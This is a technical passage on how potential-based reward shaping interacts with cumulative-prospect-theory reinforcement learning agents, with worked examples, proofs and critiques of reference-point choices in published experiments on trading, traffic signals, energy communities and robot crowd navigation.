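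A CPT agent needs more than this. Suppose episodes start in A or B with equal probability, and both lead to the same choice between 2 for certain and an even chance of 5 or 0. The designer mistakenly thinks B is more promising and sets Φ(A) = −5 and Φ(B) = 5. Shaping adds 5 to every return from A and subtracts 5 from every return from B, so the average offset is zero. The table gives the CPT value of the return over all episodes, with x₀ = 0.

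| Policy | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Safe from both | 1.84 | −0.35 |
| Gamble from A, safe from B | 1.71 | 0.05 |
| Safe from A, gamble from B | 1.71 | −0.39 |
| Gamble from both | 1.73 | 0.02 |

Without shaping, the best of these policies plays safe from both states. With shaping, the best one gambles from A and plays safe from B, although the two situations differ only in the designer's mistake. Lowering x₀ by the average potential does not help, because that average is zero. If the agent instead computed a separate CPT value for each start state, it would gamble from both.

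When the start state is random, shaping can change the best policy even under objectives that are unaffected by constant offsets. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) makes translation invariance part of the definition of a risk measure, and with a fixed start state this property ensures that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example, an agent that maximises the average of its worst half of episodes plays safe from both states without shaping. With shaping, every episode from B is worse than every episode from A, so the worst half consists of the episodes from B. Gambling from B averages −2.5 and playing safe gives −3, so the agent gambles there.

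Skalse and colleagues call a potential k-initial if it equals k at every possible start state and zero at terminal states. Shaping with such a potential lowers every return by k. They also prove that, in discounted tasks, any change of rewards that lowers every possible return by k must be k-initial shaping, apart from changes to rewards the agent can never receive. When k = 0, all returns stay the same, so any objective that depends only on the return ranks policies as it did before shaping.

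If the potential differs between start states, the correction must too. The designer can add Φ(s₀) back to each return before computing the CPT value, or equivalently compare each return with x₀ − Φ(s₀) for its own start state. In the method of Ávila Pires and colleagues, the designer can choose the initial stock as a function of the start state, and setting it to Φ(s₀) cancels the shaping exactly.

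### Potential left over at the end

If the potential is not zero where an episode ends, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) can change the best policy even for expected reward. No single shift of the reference point corrects this, because different episodes gain different amounts. One exception is an undiscounted task in which all terminal states have the same potential k, since shaping then adds the same offset, k − Φ(s₀), to every return from s₀.

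For expected reward, it is enough that the agent's actions cannot influence the average of the leftover term, but CPT requires a stronger condition. Suppose each episode ends, by pure chance, in a state with a potential of 5 or −5, and Φ(Start) = 0. The safe option then returns 7 or −3, which scores −0.35, while the gamble returns 10, 5, 0 or −5, which scores 0.02. The added noise makes the agent gamble, even though it leaves both expected returns unchanged.

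A small leftover shaping term can also matter more to a CPT agent than to one that maximizes expected return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stopped episodes after 324 steps without setting the potential of the last state to zero. With their discount factor of 0.99, a final potential of −1 leaves about −0.04 in the return, and the difference between two policies' expected returns can change by at most about 0.08. For a CPT agent with the standard parameters, a return exactly at the reference point would become a loss with a value of −0.13, because the value function is steepest near the reference point. Without discounting, the full −1 would remain in the return.

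Some newer shaping methods do not start from a potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Generalized Reward Matching, that gives the agent bonuses for exploring and subtracts each one, suitably discounted, before the episode ends. The bonuses and subtractions add up to zero in every episode, so the method is safe for a CPT agent that scores the whole return.

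The paper's own method can change a CPT agent's choice, because it lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions and intervenes only when a bonus would change which actions have the highest expected reward. In the two-option example, it could allow a bonus of 1 for gambling, since gambling already has the higher average. A CPT agent with x₀ = 0 would then compare a certain 2, worth 1.84, with an even chance of 6 or 1, worth 2.61, and would switch to the gamble. A designer may still want the method, because the earlier methods did worse in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are extremely rare, and none of them beat an agent that kept its exploration bonuses.

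### An agent that replans midway

So far, we have assumed that the agent scores the whole return from the start. Some agents instead choose again partway through, scoring only the rewards still to come and ignoring rewards already collected. Shaping changes the remaining return from state s by −Φ(s), which shifts such an agent's reference point from x₀ to x₀ + Φ(s). The reference point therefore varies with the state, even if Φ(s₀) = 0.

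Suppose a single action with no reward leads from Start to a state called Middle, where the agent chooses between the certain 2 and the gamble. Let Φ be 0 at Start, 3 at Middle and 0 at the end, with γ = 1 and x₀ = 0. The first step now brings 3, after which the safe option brings −1 and the gamble 2 or −3. The return over the whole episode is still 2 for the safe option and 5 or 0 for the gamble, so at Start the agent plans to play safe. At Middle, an agent that ignores the 3 it has already received values the safe option at −2.25 and the gamble at −1.91, so it gambles. Without shaping, it would play safe at Middle, as planned.

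The designer can lower the reference point by Φ(s) whenever the agent replans from state s, so that the agent chooses as it would without shaping. Alternatively, the agent can keep a running total of its rewards and count it as part of the return. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(s) − Φ(s₀) to the rewards received on the way to s and −Φ(s) to those still to come. The sum is −Φ(s₀), so the reference point only needs to be corrected for the start state.

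A replanning agent can remain inconsistent even after the effect of shaping is removed. As the survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, part of an optimal risk-sensitive policy may not be optimal on its own. Some of this inconsistency comes from forgetting past rewards, and keeping a running total fixes that part. Probability weighting causes the rest. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that choosing the best action one step at a time can fail unless the objective is indifferent to mixtures, meaning that a plan at least as good as another from every state must remain so when chance picks the state. The shaped task with start states A and B violates this condition. The agent does better to gamble from each state when it scores the two separately, but to play safe from B when it scores all episodes together.

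## Shaping when each step is scored separately

An agent that scores its whole return has to finish an episode before it can judge any part of it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn after every step instead, and they rely on a Bellman equation to do so:

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)],

where V(s) is the best expected return from state s, and s′ is the next state. The CPT value of a return has no such equation, because, as Lepel and Barakat explain, the nonlinear value and weighting functions destroy the additivity behind it. With the standard parameters, two rewards of 1 are worth 1.84 as a total of 2, but 2 if the agent scores them one at a time and adds the results.

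Researchers who want step-by-step learning therefore change the objective by applying a prospect-theoretic transformation inside the Bellman equation. Whether shaping is still safe depends on where they apply it.

### Where the transformation enters

The simplest choice is a per-step objective, which transforms each reward and then adds up the results, so the agent maximises the expected sum of γ^t v(r_t). This objective has an ordinary Bellman equation, with v(r) in place of r.

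Lin (2013), in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, nests the scores instead. If ρ is the CPT value of what can happen in one step, the value of a three-step episode is

ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂))).

This is a recursive objective, since each score includes the value of everything that follows. Lin proves that dynamic programming finds the best policy for finite tasks if ρ never falls when outcomes improve and doubles when they double, along with some technical conditions. The power function with exponent 0.88 fails the doubling condition, so Lin's CPT application uses a linear value function with no loss aversion and keeps only the probability weighting. In one example, a person chooses each period between a normal job and a business with a 1-in-1,000 chance of riches. The best policy is random, and a poor person following it starts the business with probability 0.92 in the first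 period and 0.85 in the second.

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* uses a recursive objective, although it describes the objective as a sum of CPT-valued costs, which sounds per-step. Its equations apply the CPT value to the cost of a step plus the value of what follows, with a reference point fixed at zero. The paper is also ambiguous about how the agent treats the risk of landing in a bad state, because its equations and algorithm differ. In the equations, the agent averages over the possible next states before scoring, while in the algorithm it samples next states, adds the cost and the future value for each, sorts the totals and scores them.

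In its larger test, a grid with four obstacles, the agent trained on CPT values entered the lowest-cost obstacle 0.01 times per run on average, against 29.82 times for an agent trained on expected cost. This is weak evidence for the CPT objective, because the expected-cost agent had probably not finished learning. Each visit incurred ten times the cost of an ordinary step, so an agent that had properly minimised expected cost would hardly have made thirty of them. Loss aversion also played no part, since all costs were positive and λ was 1.

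The remaining methods build on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it computes the prediction error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over next actions a′, and moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards closing the gap. Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, pass only the next state's value, max Q(s′, a′), through an S-shaped function and leave the immediate reward alone. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, transform the whole prediction error. Their agent changes Q(s, a) in proportion to u(δ), where u can be a prospect-theoretic value function with a kink at zero. Borkar and Chandak list this option too but set it aside as a departure from the original logic of Q-learning, in which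 each new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one.

A route with no rewards shows how much the placement matters. The agent goes from Start to Middle to End, with γ = 1, and the potential is 4 at Middle and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 4 on the step into Middle and subtracts 4 on the step out. Without shaping, every objective gives the route a value of 0. The table shows its value with shaping, using the standard value function and a reference point of zero wherever the method needs one.

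| What the agent transforms | Value of the route with shaping |
|---|---|
| The whole return | 0 |
| Each reward | −4.23 |
| The next state's value (Borkar and Chandak) | −3.62 |
| The reward plus the next state's value (recursive CPT) | −6.98 |
| The prediction error (Shen and colleagues) | 0 |

### Why the hints no longer cancel

Under a per-step objective, the agent transforms the +4 and the −4 before it adds them. The gain is worth 3.39 and the loss −7.62, so the round trip has a net value of −4.23. Loss aversion alone would make the net value negative. With a linear value function and a λ of 2.25, it would be −5.

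The agent therefore avoids detours. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and a bonus of 2 lies four units off the route. If the agent can reach the bonus in one move and return in another, the move out scores −7.62, the bonus 1.84 and the move back 3.39. The total is −2.39, so the agent skips the bonus. It would take the detour only for a bonus above about 5.2, whereas without shaping it would do so for any bonus.

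The score also depends on how a change in potential is divided into steps. A rise of 4 scores 3.39 in one step, 4 in four steps of 1, and 6.95 in 400 steps of 0.01, because diminishing sensitivity makes the first part of any gain count most. For losses, one large step is preferred to several small ones, since one loss of 4 scores −7.62 and four losses of 1 score −9. Shortening a simulation's time step can therefore make the same rise more attractive without changing the potential.

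With enough small steps, an agent can profit from going in circles. Suppose the potential rises by h in n equal steps and then falls back in one. A lap scores

h^0.88 (n^0.12 − 2.25),

which is positive once n reaches 861. Few tasks contain such a loop, but the threshold depends heavily on the parameters. With the exponent of 0.6 and λ of 2.5 that Lepel and Barakat gave their whole-return agent, ten steps are enough. A climb of twenty steps of 1, followed by a drop of 20, would then bring a per-step agent 4.9 per lap in a task with no real rewards. Ng and colleagues designed potential-based shaping to rule out exactly this behaviour, the circling of the simulated bicycle.

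A potential that is zero at Start can still change the choice between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0. A per-step agent with no probability weighting values the gamble at half of 4.12, or 2.06, and prefers it to the safe option's 1.84. If the potential is 4 at both Good and Bad, the gamble's rewards become 4 on the first step, then 1 or −4. The gamble's score falls to 0.08, so the agent chooses the safe option. This potential would have no effect on a whole-return agent.

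No choice of curve avoids the problem. Suppose the agent transforms each reward with an increasing function f, and two routes from Start both pay x and then y before ending. One passes through state M and the other through state N. Both score f(x) + γf(y), so both are optimal. Now give M a potential of c and leave every other potential at zero. If shaping is safe, the tie must survive:

f(x + γc) + γf(y − c) = f(x) + γf(y).

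Set y = c and write g(z) for f(z) − f(0). The condition becomes g(x + γc) = g(x) + γg(c). With x = 0 it gives g(γc) = γg(c), so

g(x + γc) = g(x) + g(γc).

Since x and c can be any numbers, g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b) for all a and b. The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through the origin, so f must be affine, meaning f(z) = mz + n with m > 0. Conversely, every affine f is safe, because shaping then changes the score of every episode that starts in s₀ by the same amount, −mΦ(s₀).

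A designer who wants a per-step objective can easily avoid the problem by having the agent transform the original reward first and add the shaping term afterwards, which gives v(r) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The transformed rewards v(r) are then the rewards of an ordinary MDP, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies in full.

### Recursive scores that keep the guarantee

In a recursive objective, the value of a state satisfies

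V(s) = max over actions of ρ(r + γV(s′)),

where ρ is the one-step score. Shaping is safe for every potential if ρ is translation equivariant, so that adding a sure amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.

The proof consists of guessing the solution of the shaped equation and checking it. The guess is V(s) − Φ(s). With shaping, the amount inside the score is the shaped reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state:

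r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential of the next state cancels before the agent scores an action, whichever state comes next. The only potential left is Φ(s), which the agent knows when it chooses. By translation equivariance, every action's score is exactly Φ(s) lower than it would be without shaping. The same actions are therefore still best, and the best score is V(s) − Φ(s), as guessed. The guess also holds at terminal states, because the value and the potential are both zero there.

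In a task with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the end shows that this is the only solution. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and ρ must never fall when outcomes improve. If two candidate solutions differ by at most ε, one update brings them within γε of each other, and repeated updates bring both to the same values. Translation equivariance also helps here. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* notes in a footnote that its convergence proof would have followed directly if the CPT value had this property.

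The certainty equivalent of exponential utility passes the test, and so does conditional value at risk, taken here as the average over the worst half of outcomes. Random start states can break the guarantee when an agent applies conditional value at risk to the whole return, but they don't break it here because under the recursion the agent chooses separately in every state.

Shaping can change the agent's choice if the score at each step leaves out the next state's value. An agent might, for example, apply conditional value at risk to each reward separately and add up the results. In the four-state example, each reward of the gamble is certain once the agent knows its state and action, so the gamble scores its average, 2.5, and beats the certain 2. If the designer gives Good a potential of 5 and all other states zero, the first reward becomes 5 or 0 and the second is always 0. The agent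 now counts the uncertainty as risk because it falls within a single reward. The worst half of the first reward is 0, so the gamble scores 0 and the agent takes the certain 2.

Shen and colleagues' method keeps the guarantee even with a full prospect-theoretic value function. Lowering every estimate Q(s, a) by Φ(s) exactly cancels the effect of shaping on the prediction error δ, so u(δ) is also unchanged. If the shaped agent starts with these lowered estimates, all its updates match those of the unshaped agent. The method's rule for choosing actions depends only on differences between the estimates in a state, so the two agents also explore in the same way.

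Learning settles when the average of u(δ) is zero. (The general version allows a target other than zero.) The value of an action is then the amount m that solves

E[u(r + γV(s′) − m)] = 0.

The agent judges gains and losses relative to m, so the reference point moves with the values. With the standard value function as u, the gamble of 5 or 0 is worth 1.42. Shaping with a potential of 3 lowers the gamble's value to −1.58 and the value of the certain 2 to −1.

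Shen and colleagues' convergence proof requires the slope of u to stay between two positive bounds. The power function violates this near zero, where it becomes infinitely steep, and for very large outcomes, where it becomes almost flat. They suggest modifying the function in those regions. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes the assumption and proves convergence for a prospect-type value function when rewards are bounded.

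Shen and colleagues' comparison with human behaviour also favours transforming the error. Thirty people played 80 rounds of an investment game, making three linked decisions per round about how many euros to put into a fictional stock. The researchers fitted several learning models to each person's choices and compared them by a measure that penalises extra parameters. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, the model with transformed errors improved the measure by 500 points, and a per-step model with transformed rewards improved it by 23. According to the fitted curves, most people were cautious about better-than-expected outcomes and risk-seeking about worse-than-expected ones. This is only one task, but it is some evidence that transforming the error, the safer option, can describe human choices at least as well as transforming the reward.

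However, translation equivariance makes an agent less realistic. Such an agent prefers the certain 2 to the gamble at every offset, so it cannot become more willing to gamble when all its prospects turn into losses. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did respond to offsets, so a designer cannot fully protect an agent against offsets and also have it respond to them as people do.

### Recursive CPT with a fixed reference point

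The CPT value is not translation equivariant, so the leftover Φ(s) does not simply shift the score by the same amount. In every state, the agent chooses as if its reference point were higher by Φ(s).

A recursive CPT agent makes the same mistake as the agent that replans midway when given the same task, in which the choice between the certain 2 and the gamble comes at Middle and the potential is 3 there and 0 elsewhere. Shaping lowers the score of the certain 2 from 1.84 to −2.25 and the score of the gamble from 1.73 to −1.91, so the recursive agent chooses the gamble.

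The error also affects earlier choices. Seen from Start, the value of going to Middle is 1.71 without shaping. With shaping it falls to 1.08, the CPT value of 3 − 1.91. If Start also offered a sure reward of 1.6, which has a CPT value of 1.51, shaping would make the agent take it instead of going to Middle, even though the potential at Start is zero.

Repeated scoring can magnify such errors. With the standard value function, a sure loss of 1 scores −2.25. One step earlier, the agent scores that number again and gets −4.59, and one step before that, −8.61. Without discounting, the value approaches about −861 as the delay grows, while the value of any sure gain approaches 1. This happens even without shaping, but shaping creates negative amounts that repeated scoring can magnify. Repeated scoring is why the route with no rewards scored −6.98 under recursive CPT and only −4.23 under the per-step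 objective.

Lin's linear version does not magnify sure amounts, but it can still fail because the standard weighting functions for gains and losses don't mirror each other. If every amount the agent scores stays on one side of the reference point, though, the linear version is translation equivariant over that range. Shaping is therefore safe when no reward is negative and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, because the amounts r + γV(s′) − Φ(s) then never fall below zero.

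Borkar and Chandak's method fails for a different reason. The agent applies the transformation to the next state's value but not to the shaping term that should offset it. The two cancel for every potential only if the transformation has a slope of 1 everywhere. In the four-state example, with the standard value function in place of their smooth curve, the gamble is worth 2.06 and beats the certain 2. If the designer gives Good a potential of 6, which is 1 more than its true value, and leaves the others at zero, Good is worth −1 after shaping, which the value function turns into −2.25. The gamble is then worth half of 6 − 2.25, or 1.88, so the agent chooses the certain 2.

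Borkar and Chandak's agents can also settle on different values from different starting estimates if the curve is steeper than 1/γ somewhere. Shaping moves the values along the curve, so it could change which of these outcomes the agent reaches. Their analysis assumes rewards are never negative, but shaping can make them negative.

### Letting the reference point follow the potential

A designer can restore the guarantee for recursive CPT with two corrections in each state. The first lowers the reference point from x₀ to x₀ − Φ(s), which undoes the shift in what counts as a gain. The resulting score is V(s), but the solution of the shaped equation should be V(s) − Φ(s), so the second correction subtracts Φ(s) from the score before passing it back to earlier states.

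At Middle, the reference point becomes −3 and the options again score 1.84 and 1.73. Subtracting 3 from the better score leaves −1.16. At Start, the agent evaluates 3 − 1.16 = 1.84, which scores 1.71, as it did without shaping. If the designer forgot the subtraction, the agent would evaluate 4.84 at Start and find states with a high potential far too attractive.

The second correction is unnecessary if the agent passes back certainty equivalents instead of CPT values. The certainty equivalent is an amount of reward, so when all outcomes and the reference point fall by Φ(s), it falls by Φ(s) too. Passing back certainty equivalents also stops the repeated scoring from magnifying sure losses. Lin's general definition of the CPT score allows a movable reference point because it subtracts a benchmark from the outcome before scoring, but the application sets this benchmark to zero.

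The corrected reference point depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no extra memory. This would change if the reference point depended on the past. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies agents whose preferences change with factors such as accumulated wealth or habits. Under conditions that include consistency over time, a Bellman equation holds again once the state includes a summary of the relevant past, and Haskell derives the smallest sufficient summary.

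Some agents apply prospect theory only when they choose an action. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), agents in repeated games use Q-learning to estimate payoffs and then choose the option whose estimates have the highest prospect-theoretic value. If an agent that chose this way had learned ordinary expected returns, shaping its rewards with Φ would lower every estimate in state s by Φ(s). Adding Φ(s) back before the prospect-theoretic transformation would restore the original choice.

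These objectives differ greatly in how many shaping quantities the designer must account for. For a whole-return agent with a fixed start state, the effect of shaping depends only on Φ(s₀), which the designer can set to zero. For recursive CPT in a task with 100 states, up to 100 potentials matter, and setting the first to zero protects only the choice made in that state, and only if the later values are right. Under a per-step objective, the distortion depends on the shaping term of every transition. A reference point that followed those terms would have to move by the full amount of each one, which would cancel the terms and leave the agent without their guidance.

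## How designers choose a fixed reference point

The designer of a CPT agent must choose the reference point x₀, but prospect theory offers little guidance. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1991 that the reference point usually matches a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and social comparisons can also influence it. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) object that this leaves too much freedom to test the theory rigorously. A reviewer of the traffic-signal paper by Prashanth and colleagues asked whether each application needs its own guidelines for choosing reference points. The reviewer also knew of an earlier attempt to use CPT in reinforcement learning that was never published because nobody could say where the parameters should come from.

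Designers use zero, the status quo, a target, the worst attainable outcome or a value fitted to human data as the reference point. The table applies some of these to the choice between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0, with the standard parameters.

| Reference point | x₀ | Certain option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attainable return, if a third option returns −3 | −3 | 4.12 | 4.15 | gamble |
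| Zero | 0 | 1.84 | 1.73 | certain |
| Highest return the agent can guarantee | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | certain |
| Target of 3 | 3 | −2.25 | −1.91 | gamble |
| Target of 5 | 5 | −5.92 | −4.21 | gamble |

An offset can change the agent's choice only if the reference point x₀ is a fixed number, such as zero. If x₀ is instead set by a rule, such as "the worst attainable return", the offset shifts x₀ and the returns by the same amount, so gains and losses relative to x₀ stay the same.

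### Zero

Setting x₀ to zero assumes that a return of zero means something to the people the agent serves, but often it only reflects how the designer happened to write the rewards. Suppose a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, and every policy eventually gets there. One route always takes 50 steps, and another takes 40 or 60 with equal probability. With x₀ = 0, all returns are losses, and the agent prefers the variable route (a prospect-theoretic value of −69.1 against −70.4). If the designer also adds a reward of 100 at the goal, which is an equally ordinary way to ask for a short trip, all returns are gains and the agent prefers the fixed route (31.3 against 30.3).

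Zero has a clearer meaning in Lepel and Barakat's trading experiment. Their agent trades Bitcoin against the dollar, using price data from May 2018 to March 2022. At each of 25 steps, it can bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the portfolio's new value to its old value, after fees and interest. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final value to the initial value, so a total of zero means the portfolio ended at its starting value.

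They trained agents with several reference points and found that agents with smaller reference points achieved larger CPT values. The values would have differed this way even if all the agents had traded identically, because lowering the reference point x₀ turns some losses into gains and shrinks the remaining losses. This raises the score of any policy, including one that never trades.

The result therefore shows that the score changed, but not whether the agents behaved differently. In the table above, the better option's score falls steadily as x₀ rises, while the choice switches from the gamble to the certain option and back. Detecting a change in policy would require comparing how often the agents took each position, or rescoring them all with the same reference point.

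### The worst attainable outcome

If x₀ is the worst return any policy could produce, every outcome is a gain or zero, and loss aversion has no effect. The agent is still somewhat cautious because the value function is curved, and it still distorts probabilities.

This rule is flawed because the reference point depends on outcomes the agent would never choose. With only the certain 2 and the gamble available, the worst return is 0 and the agent takes the certain 2. Adding a third option that always returns −3 lowers the reference point to −3. The agent has no reason to take the new option, but it now prefers the gamble to the certain 2. In a large task, a designer may not know the worst attainable return, and a single disastrous but avoidable state can determine it.

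### The status quo

Prashanth and colleagues took the status quo as the reference point in their traffic-signal experiment, using a pre-timed controller that changes the lights on a fixed schedule. A driver has a gain if their delay is shorter than the delay on the same path under that controller, and a loss if it is longer. The objective adds up the CPT values for all paths, weighting each by its share of the drivers.

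They trained one controller on this objective, one on the same objective without probability weighting, and one on the average delay. Training took 200 iterations, each with two simulations of 500 steps. They then tested each controller in 100 simulations of 1,000 steps. The controller without probability weighting had a CPT value between those of the other two. The pre-timed controller itself scored −46.14.

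This score would be zero if the reference were the pre-timed controller's own delay in the same run, so the reference was probably something like a typical delay for each path, with individual delays scattered around it. Under the standard parameters, which the experiment used, an even chance of beating or missing the reference by 10 scores −4.56. A controller can therefore match the reference on average and still have a negative score, and a new controller can improve on that score just by making delays more regular.

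Retuning the benchmark signal schedule would change the objective even if the roads stayed the same. Suppose drivers on one path wait 10 minutes under the existing schedule. A steady new plan would make the wait 8 minutes every time, and a variable one would make it 5 or 10 minutes with equal probability. Relative to the schedule, the steady plan is a certain gain of 2 minutes and the variable plan is an even chance of gaining 5 minutes or nothing, so a CPT controller picks the steady plan. If engineers had already improved the old schedule so that the wait was 7 minutes, the steady plan would be a certain loss of 1 minute and the variable plan an even chance of gaining 2 minutes or losing 3, so the controller would pick the variable plan.

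This reference point also favours drivers who are already well served. Starting from the existing delays, the controller would add a minute to the wait on one path only if it could save more than 2.5 minutes on another path with equal traffic. That holds even if drivers on the second path currently wait far longer. Drivers may also get used to the new signals and would then no longer compare their delays with those under the old schedule.

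### A status quo that varies with circumstances

When the future is uncertain, "no change" can lead to several outcomes. *A Decision-Making Framework for New Member Integration in Renewable Energy Communities* (Sadoine, Brihaye and De Grève, 2026) compares two ways of turning these outcomes into a reference point. It simulates a five-member community of households that share locally generated electricity. The community can adjust its local prices and is considering whether to admit a new member, who may invest in solar panels or a battery. Retail electricity prices follow one of three scenarios over 20 years.

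Changing nothing gives one result in each of the three price scenarios. The worst-case reference is the worst of these results, and the scenario-dependent reference is the result for whichever scenario occurs.

The choice of reference point can reverse a decision. Suppose a household's bill will be 10 or 20 with equal probability, and a fixed-price contract would make it 13. With the worst-case reference of 20, the contract is a sure gain of 7, while doing nothing gives an equal chance of gaining 10 or 0. The household signs because the contract scores 5.54 and doing nothing scores 3.19. With the scenario-dependent reference, doing nothing always scores zero. The contract is a loss of 3 if prices stay low and a gain of 7 if they rise, which scores −0.35. The household refuses, although the contract would save it 2 on average.

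The next table gives three of Sadoine and colleagues' results. In all three, candidates for membership have Tversky and Kahneman's value function, and the community aims to cut carbon emissions.

| Case | Expected-value agents | Worst-case reference | Scenario-dependent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community short of power, chooses a member | Admits a candidate, no investment, local prices unchanged | Same | Same candidate adds 2 kW of solar panels, local prices rise |
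| Same community, candidate moves first | Candidate joins with a battery, local prices fall | Same | Candidate joins with 2 kW of solar panels, local prices rise |
| Community with surplus power, chooses a member | Admits a candidate with a battery | Admits nobody | Admits the candidate with a battery |

Neither reference point gives results consistently closer to the expected-value result. Actions did not change under most combinations of goals and parameters. In the surplus community, they changed only for the combination of goals in the third row. In the second row, the candidate's expected costs over the 20 years differ between the two outcomes by only about 43 euros in 30,000, so the reference point may have decided between nearly equal outcomes. Sadoine and colleagues knew of no estimates of prospect-theory parameters for energy communities, so they used values from studies of individuals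 and of firms.

A scenario-dependent reference varies between scenarios but subtracts the same amount from every option within each one. The household's choices do not affect retail prices, so the average amount subtracted is the same whatever the household does. An agent that maximised expected reward would therefore rank the options as it would without the reference. The ranking can change if the reference depends on something the agent can influence.

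### A target that depends on the outcome

A target suits cases where falling short does real harm, as when someone needs a minimum sum to pay the rent. The designer has to know which level matters, and the agent has to be able to reach it. In the two-option example, a target of 3 makes the agent gamble because the certain 2 falls short. A target that no policy can reach makes every outcome a loss, which tends to encourage gambling.

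Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, used a target that moves with the outcome of the episode. They trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd and reach a goal 10 metres away. At each step the robot lost 0.02 and received 0.1 for each metre it moved closer to the goal. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, hit a pedestrian or ran out of time. A collision carried no separate penalty, but the robot forfeited any further reward for progress.

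The progress reward has the form of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the goal, except that the potential is not zero when a collision ends the episode. The task depends on this exception. If the designer set the potential to zero at every ending, the progress reward would total 1 in every episode, and the robot could maximise its return by hitting someone immediately.

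Let P be the fraction of the distance covered by the end of the episode and C the total time penalty. The return is then

G = P − C.

Markowitz and colleagues set the reference point to

x₀ = 0.5 − 0.3P.

The 0.5 is the progress reward for getting halfway. The other term is an allowance for time, worth 15 steps for a complete trip and proportionally less for a partial one. They scaled it because the robot would otherwise get undue credit for running into a pedestrian early, since a short episode incurs little time penalty.

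The agent scores the difference between the return and the reference point:

G − x₀ = (P − C) − (0.5 − 0.3P) = 1.3P − C − 0.5.

An agent with a fixed reference point of 0.5 and a progress reward of 0.13 per metre instead of 0.1 would get exactly the same score, so the outcome-dependent reference implicitly changes the reward.

The reference point in *Deep CPT-RL* can reverse the ranking of two guaranteed outcomes. An instant collision covers no distance at almost no time cost, so its return is about 0. A slow trip that covers 40 per cent of the distance at a time cost of 0.5 returns −0.1. An expected-reward agent prefers the collision, and so does a CPT agent with any fixed reference point, because its value function increases with the return. With the reference point in *Deep CPT-RL*, the collision falls short by 0.5 and the slow trip by 0.48, so the agent prefers the slow trip.

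That may well be better behaviour, but it comes from rewarding progress more and would appear without prospect theory. A different formula could do harm. If a designer reasoned that a robot that has come far should expect more, and set x₀ = 0.5 + 1.2P, the agent would score −0.2P − C − 0.5, so making progress would lower its score.

Markowitz and colleagues first trained a neural network to maximise expected return in a crowd of 10 pedestrians. They then retrained its last layer on each of three objectives: average return, CPT value and the average of the worst 25 per cent of returns (CVaR). They tested each agent in 5,000 episodes with 10 pedestrians and again with 11 to 15. The 1 per cent quantile in the table separates the worst 1 per cent of returns from the rest.

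| Pedestrians | Objective | Mean return | 1% quantile | Metres covered | Steps taken | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Average | 0.418 | −0.172 | 6.23 | 10.26 | 29.4% |
| 10 | CPT | 0.432 | −0.085 | 6.63 | 11.52 | 34.3% |
| 10 | CVaR | 0.262 | −0.029 | 4.35 | 8.61 | 2.8% |
| 11–15 | Average | 0.358 | −0.066 | 5.39 | 9.07 | 18.8% |
| 11–15 | CPT | 0.375 | −0.123 | 5.86 | 10.55 | 24.0% |
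| 11–15 | CVaR | 0.239 | −0.020 | 3.81 | 7.14 | 1.8% |

The CPT agent moved a little more slowly, got further and reached the goal more often than the agent trained on average return. Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to CPT's harsher treatment of bad outcomes, but the hidden change of reward would also be expected to produce this pattern. It raises the value of a metre of progress from five steps of time to six and a half, so the agent has more reason to wait for a gap in the crowd.

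The CPT agent also had a higher average return than the agent trained to maximize average return. The latter had therefore not found the best policy, and some of the difference may come from incomplete training. A fairer test would compare an agent trained on the average of 1.3P − C with a CPT agent trained with x₀ fixed at 0.5.

The safety results are also mixed. With 10 pedestrians, the CPT agent had a better 1 per cent quantile than the agent trained on average return. In the larger crowds, its quantile was worse (−0.123 against −0.066), although Markowitz and colleagues describe the differences between the two agents as preserved in those crowds.

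### Which reference points people use

If a CPT agent is meant to value outcomes as people do, its reference point should be the one people use. Baillon and colleagues tried to identify that reference point by asking 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices, each between two options with known payoffs and probabilities. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real, and those who did earned, on average, more than half the country's average weekly wage.

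Baillon and colleagues fitted a model in which each person follows one of six rules. The table applies the rules to a choice between a lottery that pays 100 or 0 with equal probability and one that pays 75 with probability 0.25 and 25 otherwise. The shares are median estimates for the population, so they do not add up to exactly 100 per cent.

| Rule | Reference point in the example | Estimated share |
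|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| The higher of the two minimum payoffs | 25 | 30% |
| The lottery itself, with each of its payoffs as a possible reference | 100 or 0; 75 or 25 | 20% |
| The lower of the two maximum payoffs | 75 | 10% |
| Each lottery's expected value | 50; 37.5 | 6% |
| The most likely payoff | 25 | 1% |

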